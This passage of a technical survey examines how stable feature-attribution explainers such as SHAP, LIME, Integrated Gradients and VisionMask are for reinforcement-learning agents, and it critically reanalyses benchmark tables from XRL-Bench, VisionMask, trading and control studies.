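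Their main test is a game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state the taxi is next to the passenger, and the correct action is to pick them up. The region had 9 states for an untrained agent, which wrongly drove into a wall, and 3 states for the half-trained and fully trained agents, which both chose the pickup. Those 3 states differed only in the destination, which doesn't affect whether a pickup is possible. In a second state the taxi had to drive south. The half-trained agent went north, with a region of 1 state, and the fully trained agent went south, with a region of 125. A good agent can therefore have a small or large region, depending on how precise the action has to be. On a small grid task, another agent had a region of 16 states in one position and 2 in another. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the region of 2 as a sign of brittleness, but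 region size alone isn't enough to judge whether that is right.

STACHE measures the stability of the action, not of attributions. Its regions could still serve as neighbourhoods for an attribution measure that computes the attribution in every state of the region and takes the largest change. This measure would compare only states with the same action, handle categories properly, and find the true maximum because the region is finite. However, Elashkin and Grumberg point out that a region can include states the agent could never reach from the starting point.

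Region size also complicates comparisons. A region of 125 states extends far from its starting state, and attributions at its edges may differ for good reason. A maximum over 125 states will also tend to be higher than one over 3, and a region of 1 state has no neighbours to compare. Limiting the region to a fixed distance and reporting how many states remain would make scores easier to compare. The search is also slow when regions are large, so there is also a version that stops at the nearest states where the action changes. The method is of little use for pixel inputs, since a change to one pixel rarely means anything. A continuous state like the lander's would first need to be divided into a grid, and choosing the grid spacing would raise the question of units again.

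## Comparisons of explainers on fixed agents

The simplest way to compare explainers is to take one trained agent, keep its weights fixed, and run every explainer on the same states. No explainer can then look stable just because it was tested on a smoother agent, but the resulting ranking may not hold for other agents.

### XRL-Bench

Xiong and colleagues used this design in XRL-Bench, released in February 2024. It covers six games with one trained agent each. In four of them the state is a list of numbers: Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game (520 numbers); Lunar Lander (8); Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart (4); and Flappy Bird (12). In Breakout and Pong the state is an image. The basketball agent learned with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. The other five are deep Q-networks, which learn action-values.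 Training stopped once an agent played well, which for Lunar Lander meant averaging more than 220 points over 100 episodes. The trained agents then played the games to generate states for the explainers, from 3,776 in Breakout to 219,392 in Lunar Lander.

Four of the seven explainers are familiar: Integrated Gradients, LIME, SARFA, and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The other three are variants of SHAP:

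- DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards through the network.
- GradientSHAP averages gradients between the state and randomly drawn baselines.
- TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees.

LIME and TabularSHAP ran only on the four games with numerical states. All explainers kept their default settings.

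The stability measure is RIS, where lower is more stable. The table gives every value, with ranks in brackets for the five explainers that ran on all six games.

| Explainer | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong | Rank sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSHAP | 1.261 (2) | 2.623 (1) | 21.104 (3) | 7.355 (1) | 0.375 (2) | 0.044 (1) | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.465 (5) | 2.800 (2) | 13.713 (1) | 10.339 (2) | 0.109 (1) | 0.758 (2) | 13 |
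| SARFA | 1.071 (1) | 6.408 (5) | 54.193 (4) | 10.419 (3) | 0.653 (4) | 2.291 (3) | 20 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.419 (4) | 3.134 (3) | 18.520 (2) | 10.732 (4) | 0.659 (5) | 5.490 (5) | 23 |
| Blurring | 1.357 (3) | 4.878 (4) | 54.694 (5) | 11.940 (5) | 0.649 (3) | 3.570 (4) | 24 |
| TabularSHAP | 1.023 | 2.646 | 30.734 | 11.403 | – | – | – |
| LIME | 1.901 | 2.871 | 34.063 | 14.691 | – | – | – |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP is the most stable on numerical states, followed by Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, and that DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients are the most stable on images. DeepSHAP has the lowest RIS in three games (Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and Pong), Integrated Gradients in two (Cart Pole and Breakout), and TabularSHAP in one (Dunk City).

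### Is DeepSHAP really the most stable?

Kendall's $W$ measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With $m$ games, $k$ explainers, rank sums $R_j$ and their mean $\bar R$, it is

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}{m^2(k^3-k)}$$

Here $m=6$, $k=5$ and $\bar R = 18$, which gives $W \approx 0.43$. This agreement is moderate, with an average rank correlation of only 0.31 between pairs of games. If the ranks within each game were random, agreement at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time, according to the Friedman test.

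The order probably isn't due to chance alone, and the table gives some reason to try DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients before the other three, but much less reason to prefer DeepSHAP to Integrated Gradients. DeepSHAP has the lower RIS in four of the six games, and six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 69% of the time. In the Nemenyi test, a common follow-up to the Friedman test, two rank sums must differ by about 15 to be significantly different at the 5% level. The largest difference here is 14, between DeepSHAP and blurring.

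The lead also depends on a single game. Without Dunk City, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients tie with rank sums of 8, and $W$ rises to 0.66. Integrated Gradients comes sixth out of seven in Dunk City, while SARFA, which is last in Lunar Lander, comes second. The Dunk City agent was trained with a different algorithm from the Lunar Lander agent, has 65 times as many inputs, and has an extra layer that processes categories such as player identity. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, and one agent per game isn't enough to determine which does. The Dunk City scores are also unusually close together, from 1.02 to 1.90, so the reversal may be partly noise.

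Ranking all seven explainers on the four games with numerical states gives even weaker evidence. DeepSHAP is first with a rank sum of 8, but the Friedman test gives a p-value of about 0.10. TabularSHAP and Integrated Gradients tie at 12, ahead of GradientSHAP at 16, which contradicts the paper's ranking of GradientSHAP as third.

All of these calculations treat each RIS value as exact, because the table has no error bars. DeepSHAP beats TabularSHAP in Lunar Lander by less than 1%, and third and fifth place in Breakout are less than 2% apart. A different sample of states could easily reverse either ranking. The paper doesn't give the size of the nudges, the number of nudges per state or the treatment of zeros, so it is hard to guess how much the scores would change. Xiong and colleagues didn't retrain any of the agents. A second Lunar Lander agent that scores 220 points might use its inputs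 differently and produce a different ranking of explainers.

### Why the explainers might differ

Xiong and colleagues attribute the good scores to gradients and say that integrating them makes explanations smoother. GradientSHAP's results don't fit this explanation well. It also averages gradients along paths from baselines, yet it ranks last of the five in both image games, and SARFA, which doesn't use gradients, has a lower rank sum. GradientSHAP may score poorly because it draws its baselines at random, which inflates RIS unless both states get the same draws.

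The blurring method is at a disadvantage in the games with numerical states, because those states have no neighbouring pixels to blur. A poor score in these games is weak evidence of how well the method works on images.

TabularSHAP's scores describe the trees that imitate the agent. A tree's output changes only when an input crosses one of its thresholds, so a small change to the input may leave the attribution unchanged even if the agent now depends on its inputs differently. TabularSHAP's low RIS in Dunk City is therefore evidence about the trees, and it applies to the agent only to the extent that the trees imitate it well.

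In practice, speed could matter more than these differences. In Dunk City, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per state, while GradientSHAP and LIME took around 10 seconds. In Lunar Lander, every explainer took less than 0.15 seconds.

### Why raw RIS values don't compare across games

Integrated Gradients has an RIS of 13.7 in Cart Pole and 2.8 in Lunar Lander. RIS also depends on where the states lie relative to zero and to the explainer's baseline, so the difference does not mean that its explanations are five times less stable in Cart Pole.

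A linear function shows this most clearly. Let $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and let the baseline be $m$. Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - m_i)$. If a nudge changes only feature $i$, by $\delta$, then its score changes by a fraction $\delta/(x_i - m_i)$ and the input by a fraction $\delta/x_i$. As long as the floor in the denominator plays no part,

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \left|\frac{x_i}{x_i - m_i}\right|$$

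With a baseline of 1, a state at 2 has an RIS of 2 and a state at 1.1 has an RIS of 11, although the function depends on its input in the same way at both points. A game whose states stay close to the baseline can therefore have a high RIS without real instability.

Zeros in the input can lower RIS, as with the lander's leg flags. Most of the Breakout screen is black. If black pixels have the value zero, that may be why every explainer scores below 0.7 on Breakout.

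Averaging the raw values over the six games gives 4.9 for Integrated Gradients and 5.5 for DeepSHAP, which reverses their order by rank sum solely because of Cart Pole. Ranking within each game prevents one game from deciding the result, but it discards the size of the differences. GradientSHAP's RIS is 125 times DeepSHAP's in Pong, and SARFA's is 2.4 times DeepSHAP's in Lunar Lander, yet both count as a gap between first and fifth.

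### An explainer trained for one agent

Apart from TabularSHAP, the explainers above need no training of their own. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisionMask, a neural network that learns to explain one agent. It takes a game frame and outputs a map for each action, with a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The agent's weights stay fixed during training. The network learns to produce maps in which the highlighted pixels alone lead the agent to its chosen action, the remaining pixels leave it with no preference between actions, and the highlighted area is small.

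The comparison used one agent in each of six visual environments: Super Mario Bros, three Atari games (Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man), the shooter VizDoom, and a driving simulation called Highway. Four were existing agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, and Zuo and colleagues trained deep Q-networks for the other two environments. The five baselines were LIME, SARFA, blurring, and two methods from image classification, RISE and Explainer. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by how the output responds when that pixel is visible. Explainer trains a network to produce masks, as VisionMask does.

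Zuo and colleagues measured stability with the local Lipschitz estimate, for which they perturbed each frame to generate its neighbours. Lower is more stable.

| Explainer | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Blurring | 20.8 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| SARFA | 68.7 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
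| Explainer | 38.1 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| VisionMask | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.89 | 1.14 |
| LIME | 69.4 | 47.9 | 17.3 | 9.1 | 22.1 | 52.7 |

RISE ranks first and LIME last in all six environments, which raises Kendall's $W$ to 0.82. Among the other four methods, $W$ is only 0.36 and the Friedman test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The rankings therefore agree mostly on first and last place, and the reasons for both placements have little to do with the agents.

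LIME's maps are binary here, so if a small perturbation moves a patch of the image across the cut-off, every pixel in the patch switches between 0 and 1. According to Zuo and colleagues, RISE does well because it uses the same type of perturbation as the stability test, so the test hardly affects it. Its maps are also almost flat, which leaves them little room to change whichever perturbation the test uses. On a sparseness scale where 100 means that a few pixels have all the attribution, RISE scores between 0.5 and 2.0, and VisionMask scores between 48 and 98.

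A flat map can still rank pixels usefully. An insertion test reveals pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracks the probability of the chosen action. In this test on Mario, RISE scored 38.0, better than LIME (30.2), SARFA (21.4) and blurring (20.2) but well below VisionMask (67.6).

### Does training give an explainer an advantage?

VisionMask may have an unfair advantage in a stability test because, once trained, it computes its maps from the frame alone, without querying the agent. If a tiny change to the frame makes the agent rely on different pixels, a smooth VisionMask network could still produce nearly the same map and get a good stability score. TabularSHAP has the same potential advantage, since it also explains the agent through a stand-in model.

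The results don't show VisionMask benefiting from this: it ranks fifth of six by rank sum, and the other trained method, Explainer, ranks fourth. VisionMask's training objective has no stability term. Zuo and colleagues tried adding one that favours smoother maps within a frame, but the Lipschitz estimate in Mario rose slightly, from 62.6 to 68.8.

Training does help on another measure, accuracy. Zuo and colleagues keep the highlighted pixels, replace the rest with background, and check whether the agent still picks the same action. VisionMask was trained to do nearly this, and it has the highest accuracy in every environment. The test frames also came from the same collection as the training frames. If the split was by frame rather than by episode, many test frames would be near-copies of frames VisionMask had already seen.

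The stability of an explainer with its own network also depends on its design choices. On the same Mario agent, VisionMask's estimate was 62.6 with its usual network design and 86.3 and 100.0 with two alternatives. It was 54.4 when the hidden pixels were filled with black and 99.6 when they were filled with a blurred image. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods in the main comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about VisionMask's estimate in Mario, which is 38.0 in the main results but 62.6 for the default settings in the later experiments. The higher figure would move VisionMask from third place to fourth in that game.

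Zuo and colleagues say that VisionMask has the best overall balance of robustness and sparseness. For their later experiments, they report sparseness divided by the Lipschitz estimate. When the same ratio is calculated from the main results, at least one baseline scores higher than VisionMask in each of the six environments. In Seaquest, for example, VisionMask's ratio is 108, compared with 626 for blurring. The paper's case for VisionMask depends on its accuracy and insertion scores.

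Even these ratios need careful interpretation, because the Lipschitz estimate depends on the scale of the scores and the paper's formula doesn't rescale them. This is one reason not to read much into the results for SARFA and blurring. SARFA was the more stable of the two in four of the six XRL-Bench games, but blurring was more stable in four of the six environments here, so the two studies together favor neither method.

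### Trading

Researchers studying a single application usually ask which explanations make sense for their agent. Portelli's (2026) master's thesis, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, includes a stability test. Portelli trained four agents, each with a different algorithm, to trade the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. Their inputs were prices, holdings and technical indicators, such as measures of momentum and volatility. Portelli trained them on data from January 2009 to June 2020 and tested them on data from the following year.

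For each test state, Portelli made small random changes to the inputs, with limits that preserved the ordering of the indicators, and computed RIS for four explainers. The table gives the medians over the test year.

| Training algorithm | SHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 1.325 | 1.066 | 1.066 | 0.565 |
| DDPG | 1.025 | 0.931 | 0.868 | 0.484 |
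| PPO | 1.059 | 1.026 | 1.044 | 0.563 |
| TD3 | 1.099 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.496 |

The plain gradient is the most stable explainer and SHAP the least for all four agents. Stability varies more between explainers than between agents.

The gradient's lead probably comes partly from the RIS formula. If an agent's output were linear in its inputs, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so its RIS would be 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, which Portelli used, would have an RIS of 1, because each score $w_i x_i$ changes by the same percentage as its input. Most of the Integrated Gradients values in the table are close to 1, so they may reflect this multiplication by the input more than any erratic behaviour. The study's version of SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets, so some of its extra instability may come from sampling error.

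Portelli ranks SHAP first and the plain gradient last on the trade-off between stability and fidelity, but the evidence on fidelity is thin. Portelli hid the features that SHAP ranked highest and checked whether a simple model trained to imitate the agent became less accurate. For the PPO agent, the imitator's average accuracy was 0.429 with SHAP's top features hidden, compared with 0.504 with random features hidden. For the TD3 agent, the imitator was more accurate with SHAP's top features hidden (0.518) than with random ones hidden (0.461). Portelli reports one set of results per agent, so they don't show that SHAP is more faithful than the other three explainers.

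Someone running one of these agents could still use the stability results. If small errors in the data make the displayed scores fluctuate, and those errors resemble Portelli's perturbations, the plain gradient's scores will fluctuate least. This doesn't establish that the plain gradient also explains trades best. The results can't support a general ranking because all four agents had the same kinds of input, the same stocks and the same test year. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement across four different tasks would be.

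### Industrial control

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents to run compressors that supply a factory with compressed air. The agents' inputs are the current pressure, demand forecasts in five-second steps, and each compressor's operating level. They compared SHAP with the average size of the gradient in four configurations, which had one or three compressors and one, three or five forecast steps.

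SHAP and the gradient method both ranked pressure first in every configuration and usually ranked the first forecast second. With three compressors and three forecast steps, SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the first forecast, but the gradient method did not.

This is a test of agreement between explainers. Bezold and colleagues didn't perturb a state and compare its attributions before and after, so the study has no stability score for either method. Two explainers can agree on the average importance of pressure even if both give erratic scores from one moment to the next, because averaging over many states smooths out the fluctuations. The averages also come from randomly generated states (800 for the gradient and 120 for SHAP), which may differ from those that occur in the factory.

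The agreement is still useful to an engineer checking this controller because it makes it less likely that the importance of pressure is an artefact of one method, and pressure is what a compressor controller should respond to. It isn't a reason to expect SHAP and gradients to agree on another controller, or to call either method stable.

### A different kind of stability

*RAISE* (2026) reports a stability analysis of explanations for simulated control tasks. These explanations identify which part of the reward, such as safety or reaching the goal, favours the agent's choice over another action, and they don't score input features. The test mixes random noise into the agent's actions, which sends it to different states, and counts how often the method finds no reason to prefer the agent's action. This happened in 35% to 45% of the states at every noise level, mostly where the two actions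 had nearly equal values. Because the test measures how often an explanation is available across the states an agent visits, an attribution could pass such a test and still change sharply between neighbouring states.

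## Rerunning the explainer with other samples and settings

An explainer can produce different attributions for the same state and agent when its random samples or settings change. Most of the comparisons on fixed agents report a single figure per explainer, so readers can't tell how much of that figure is due to those samples and settings. Researchers measure this by rerunning the explainer with other samples and settings. More computation reduces the sampling error but not the effect of a different baseline or background.

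### What changes between two runs

KernelSHAP records the agent's output for many coalitions (subsets of visible features) and fits a weighted linear model, whose coefficients are the scores. A different sample of coalitions gives different coefficients. According to *RelShap* (2026), the algorithm evaluates every coalition instead of sampling if the requested number exceeds $2^n-2$ for $n$ features. The default in Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation is twice the number of features plus 2,048. For the lander's eight inputs, the default is 2,064 and there are only 254 coalitions, so this source of randomness disappears. With 12 or more inputs, the default is too small to cover every coalition, and the scores again depend on the sample. A robot with 27 inputs has about 134 million coalitions, and the default covers 2,102 of them.

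When sampling is necessary, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, as Goldwasser and Hooker note in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023), so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions. Covert and Lee, in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), reduce the error for the same number of samples by drawing each coalition together with its complement. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing helps.

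LIME draws new neighbours on every run. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 neighbours per run, and requested the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. LIME selects features one at a time, taking whichever correlates best with what is still unexplained, so when two features correlate almost equally well, the choice depends on the sample. S-LIME tests whether the best feature's lead over the next is larger than chance would produce, and draws more neighbours if it isn't. With a test statistic of 1.0 and a required value of 1.645, it would need $1.645^2 \approx 2.7$ times as many. If two features matter equally, no sample size can settle their order, so S-LIME also limits the number of neighbours.

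Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients involve no random draws, but Integrated Gradients approximates its integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. For $f(x) = 1-\max(0,1-x)$ with baseline $x'=0$ and input $x=2$, the correct score is 1, but evaluating the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.8 with 5 steps and 0.99 with 101. The scores should add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so a researcher can detect this kind of shortfall without knowing the correct scores.

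### A new background asks a new question

The baseline in Integrated Gradients and the background data in SHAP both supply the values used to represent absent features. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) describes background data as the explainer's prior information about the population. For an agent, the population is a set of states that someone has to choose.

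Suppose a lander's main-engine thrust is linear in altitude with weight $w=-1$, and the lander is at altitude $x=0.4$. For a linear output, both methods give altitude a score of $w(x-m)$, where $m$ is the baseline or the background average. If the background covers whole flights and averages 0.8, altitude scores $+0.4$. If it covers only final approaches and averages 0.1, altitude scores $-0.3$. Both scores are correct because each is relative to its own background, and the lander is low for a whole flight but high for a final approach.

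Redrawing the background from the same population doesn't change the question being asked, so any change in the scores is sampling error. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, did this 100 times at each of several sizes for a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. The summed variance of the scores for age fell from 153 with 100 background records to 11 with 1,000. Rankings settled more slowly, with a measure of how well their exact order agreed between draws, where 1 means identical, rising only from 0.43 to 0.64. Variables in the middle of the ranking moved most. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 records, which here would have been enough to identify roughly which variables mattered but not to put them in order.

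### Background size in six control tasks

That network was a classifier. The most direct evidence on agents comes from Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one agent for each of six tasks: a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine thrust, and five tasks in which a simulated robot has to move forward quickly. They explained the components of each agent's action, such as the torque on each joint.

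They recorded 10 episodes per agent, which gave about 1,700 states for Lunar Lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to $N$ background states ($N$ from 1 to 1,000), either by random sampling or by K-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. They then ran KernelSHAP on a fixed set of 1,000 other states. The error is the root mean squared difference from the scores with 1,000 background states, in units of the action's standard deviation. They repeated each run five times and fitted a curve to the errors for $N$ up to 100. The last two columns below are calculated from those curves.

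| Task | Inputs | Error, sampling | Error, clustering | Sampling, N = 100 | Clustering, N = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | $0.53\,N^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N^{-0.83}$ | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 8 | $0.38\,N^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N^{-0.97}$ | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 11 | $0.50\,N^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N^{-0.71}$ | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker2d | 17 | $0.42\,N^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N^{-0.64}$ | 0.048 | 0.019 |
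| HalfCheetah | 17 | $0.23\,N^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N^{-0.57}$ | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 27 | $0.23\,N^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N^{-0.43}$ | 0.030 | 0.017 |

With sampling, the exponents are all close to $-0.5$, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The linear case shows why. The score is $w(x-m)$, where $m$ is the average of $N$ independent draws and has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt N$, with $\sigma$ the feature's standard deviation in the pool. This gives the score an error of $|w|\sigma/\sqrt N$, and halving it takes four times as many background states. Every state explained with the same background gets the same error, so averaging the scores over 1,000 states doesn't remove it.

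Clustering does better because the centres cover the pool more evenly than random draws do. On the fitted curves, 10 to 25 centres match 100 sampled states in every task. Engelhardt and colleagues found that clustering took seconds or minutes, while KernelSHAP could take hours, so the saving is worthwhile. Their claim that clustering also gives a faster rate of improvement doesn't hold for Ant, where clustering roughly halves the error at every $N$ but leaves the rate unchanged. The clustering exponent falls as the number of inputs grows, from 0.83 and 0.97 with 8 inputs to 0.43 with 27. Six agents are too few to establish a rule, but I would not count on the Lunar Lander rate for an agent with hundreds of inputs.

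They conclude that as few as five background states can be enough, because the error is then well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values themselves. This standard is lenient, because with five sampled states the fitted error in Lunar Lander is 0.23 standard deviations of the action, an error that could easily swap the ranks of two inputs of similar importance.

### Convergence to a reference

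These errors measure distance from the 1,000-state result, which is also an estimate. The paper doesn't specify whether those 1,000 states were sampled at random or chosen by clustering. If they were sampled at random, extending the Lunar Lander curve to $N=1000$ puts the reference's error at about 0.014, slightly more than the 0.012 for 100 cluster centres. If they were chosen by clustering, the comparison may favour clustering. The reference also comes from the same 10 episodes as the smaller sets, so an unusual flight could shift all the results together.

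A larger background also can't correct the way KernelSHAP fills in hidden features. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the states an agent visits, and the network computes $f = 11x_1 - 10x_2$, which equals the shared value in all of those states. For a state one unit above average, KernelSHAP converges to scores of $+11$ and $-10$ because it also evaluates the network at points where the inputs differ. If the explainer instead draws hidden values conditionally on the visible ones, each input gets 0.5. Both versions converge as the background grows, so convergence is no reason to prefer either.

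### Error against exact Shapley values

In small tasks, researchers can compute exact Shapley values and measure the error directly. Beechey and Şimşek did this with a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind that has 8 features and 53 states. Their method first trains a network to estimate the explained quantity when some features are hidden, then trains a second network to turn those estimates into Shapley values. For outcome explanations, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage, which means a typical error of less than 0.1 in a game where returns range from $-2$ to 1.

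The second network converged to less accurate scores when trained on the first network's estimates than when trained on exact values. Longer training doesn't fix errors in the training targets. For behaviour explanations, Beechey and Şimşek avoided this problem by replacing the first network with one randomly drawn matching state at each update. This made the scores about as accurate as those from training on exact values and halved the total training time.

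An explainer trained on states from the agent's earlier policies was also less accurate than one trained on fresh states, and reweighting the old data closed only part of the gap. When the agent and the explainer trained together, the explainer's error jumped each time the policy changed quickly. Giving the explainer 10 or 50 updates for each agent update kept the error fairly low.

The largest version of the game tested has 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, too many to compute exact values. Ten training runs on this version all converged in a similar number of updates, which shows that training is reliable. But a low loss means only that the second network reproduces the first network's estimates, which may be wrong.

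### When scores vary and the ranking doesn't

People often read an attribution as a ranking, so small changes in the scores may not matter to them. Measures for reruns differ in whether they count such changes. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) treats repeated explanations as stable when they are statistically equal. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two indices for LIME, one for whether it selects the same features in each run and one for whether it gives them the same weights. *BayLIME* (2020) measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's $W$ and adds an index of each score's dispersion, because $W$ does not reflect score changes that leave the order intact.

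Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking a reader can trust the order. They run the explainer 50 times on one instance, estimate a smooth probability density for each feature's scores, and rank the features by their mean score. The distance between two densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

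which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. The explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated by at least a threshold, here 0.9. A single feature has nothing to overlap with, so $k$ is at least 1.

The distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$ is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, where $z=\Delta/2\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A distance of 0.9 requires the means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. At that separation, if the two scores vary independently, their order reverses in about 3% of runs.

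The table shows four cases with two features. The features' scores vary independently except in the third case, where each run adds the same random amount to both.

| Case | Means | Standard deviations | $d$ | $k$ | Runs with reversed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear gap | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.999 | 2 | about 0.001% |
| More noise | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 | 4% |
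| Shared shift | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 | 0% |
| Equal means | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.12 | 0.91 | 2 | 50% |

In the first case, the first score typically ranges from about 0.5 to 0.7 over 50 runs, but the ranking almost never changes, and $k$ is correctly 2. In the third, the ranking never changes, but the measure doesn't reflect this because it treats each feature's scores separately. In the fourth, $k$ is 2 even though either order is equally likely. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that equal means with unequal spreads are a problem. Counting how often the order reverses in the 50 runs would avoid both errors and requires no density estimate.

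All their tests on real data use tabular classifiers, not agents. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME on the four datasets, and on two of them its scores were almost identical across runs. This kind of stability could be misleading for an agent with few inputs. With a fixed background and all 254 coalitions, KernelSHAP returns the same lander scores every time, so it would get a perfect $k$ of 8 (unless two inputs tied) even with a background of one state. Conti and colleagues also warn that an explainer can get the maximum while being completely unfaithful to the model.

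### Importance and return

A reliable ranking of inputs by their effect on the action may still be a poor guide to which inputs the agent needs. In their second experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues defined the importance of input $j$ as its average absolute SHAP value, scaled for each action component and averaged over all $A$ of them:

$$\mathrm{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A} \frac{\overline{|\phi_{j,i}|}}{\sigma(a_i)}$$

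Here $\phi_{j,i}$ is the SHAP value of input $j$ for action component $a_i$, and $\sigma(a_i)$ is that component's standard deviation. They then replaced one input at a time with its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If importance predicts how much the agent needs an input, replacing a more important input should result in a lower return, so importance and return should be negatively correlated.

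The correlation between importance and return was $-0.91$ in Swimmer, $-0.83$ in Lunar Lander, $-0.69$ in Walker2d, $-0.56$ in Ant and $-0.53$ in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was $-0.04$, because hiding any input made the return collapse. In Ant, importance accounted for only 31% of the variation in return, and some low-ranked inputs were vital. Videos showed the robot falling over or leaving its permitted range when those inputs were hidden. An input used for small balance corrections has little effect on the average action, but without it the robot can fall, and it can't recover from a fall.

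To see whether the Hopper task itself requires every input, they trained new agents, each without one of the inputs. Most reached a return of around 3,000, compared with 3,660 for the original agent, except those trained without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's rotation rate. The original agent had therefore come to depend on inputs that another agent could largely do without.

Two other results limit what one can learn from hiding inputs one at a time. Hiding several inputs together often caused a complete breakdown, even when each had seemed dispensable on its own. When the Swimmer agent couldn't observe the angle of its front tip, it either swam well or stopped, apparently depending on whether it guessed the correct side, so its average return matched neither outcome.

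### Sharp changes over time

The third experiment follows SHAP values through an episode of Swimmer. For the first rotor, the score of one input, the tip's velocity along the y-axis, swings from strongly positive to strongly negative and later back again. The action jumps at the same moments, and because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the action and its average, at least one of them has to jump too. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the input's importance changed.

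If the torque is always 0.8 times the velocity and the average velocity is zero, the velocity's SHAP value falls from 0.8 to $-0.8$ when the velocity falls from 1 to $-1$. A stability measure that compares successive states would record a large change even though the agent uses the input in the same way throughout, so a plot of SHAP values over time should include the action.

### What to fix, vary and report

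A comparison of explainers needs a different rule for each kind of setting.

| Setting | In the comparison | In the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, states, explained output | Keep identical for all explainers | Source of the states |
| Random seed | Vary over repeated runs | Spread of the scores, frequency of rank reversals |
| Number of coalitions, neighbours or steps | Raise until the scores settle | Final number, number of queries to the agent |
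| Background states | Redraw from one pool, then record new episodes and repeat | Size, source, sampling or clustering |
| Baseline, treatment of hidden features | Fix for the main result, then repeat with alternatives | Each choice as a separate result |

Explainers with equal sample settings can query the agent very different numbers of times. If KernelSHAP runs all 254 lander coalitions against 100 background states, it queries the agent 25,400 times for one explanation. LIME with 1,000 neighbours queries it 1,000 times. A difference in stability between the two may come from the number of queries.

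Varying the seed and the background separately also shows where the instability comes from. Suppose a study uses five background sets and runs five seeds on each. If scores agree within a set but differ between sets, the instability probably comes from the background, and drawing more coalitions won't help. The study should judge any difference between explainers against the spread over all 25 runs.

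## Retraining the agent

Varying the explainer's seed and background shows how uncertain the scores are for one agent. Retraining the agent from a different seed produces a different network, and its attributions usually differ too. Whether this difference counts against the explainer depends on how alike the two agents are.

### How alike are two trained agents?

Agents trained on the same task may choose different actions. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents by reward on each of two small control tasks and summarised each agent's behaviour as a set of rules. The rule sets overlapped substantially (0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical), but on fresh states the agents agreed on the action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu describes as indistinguishable from chance. Some of the agents were weak, which may account for part of the disagreement. Still, attributions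 for "the chosen action" would often explain different actions in different agents. Researchers can avoid this by explaining the same action for every agent, or by comparing only states where the agents agree.

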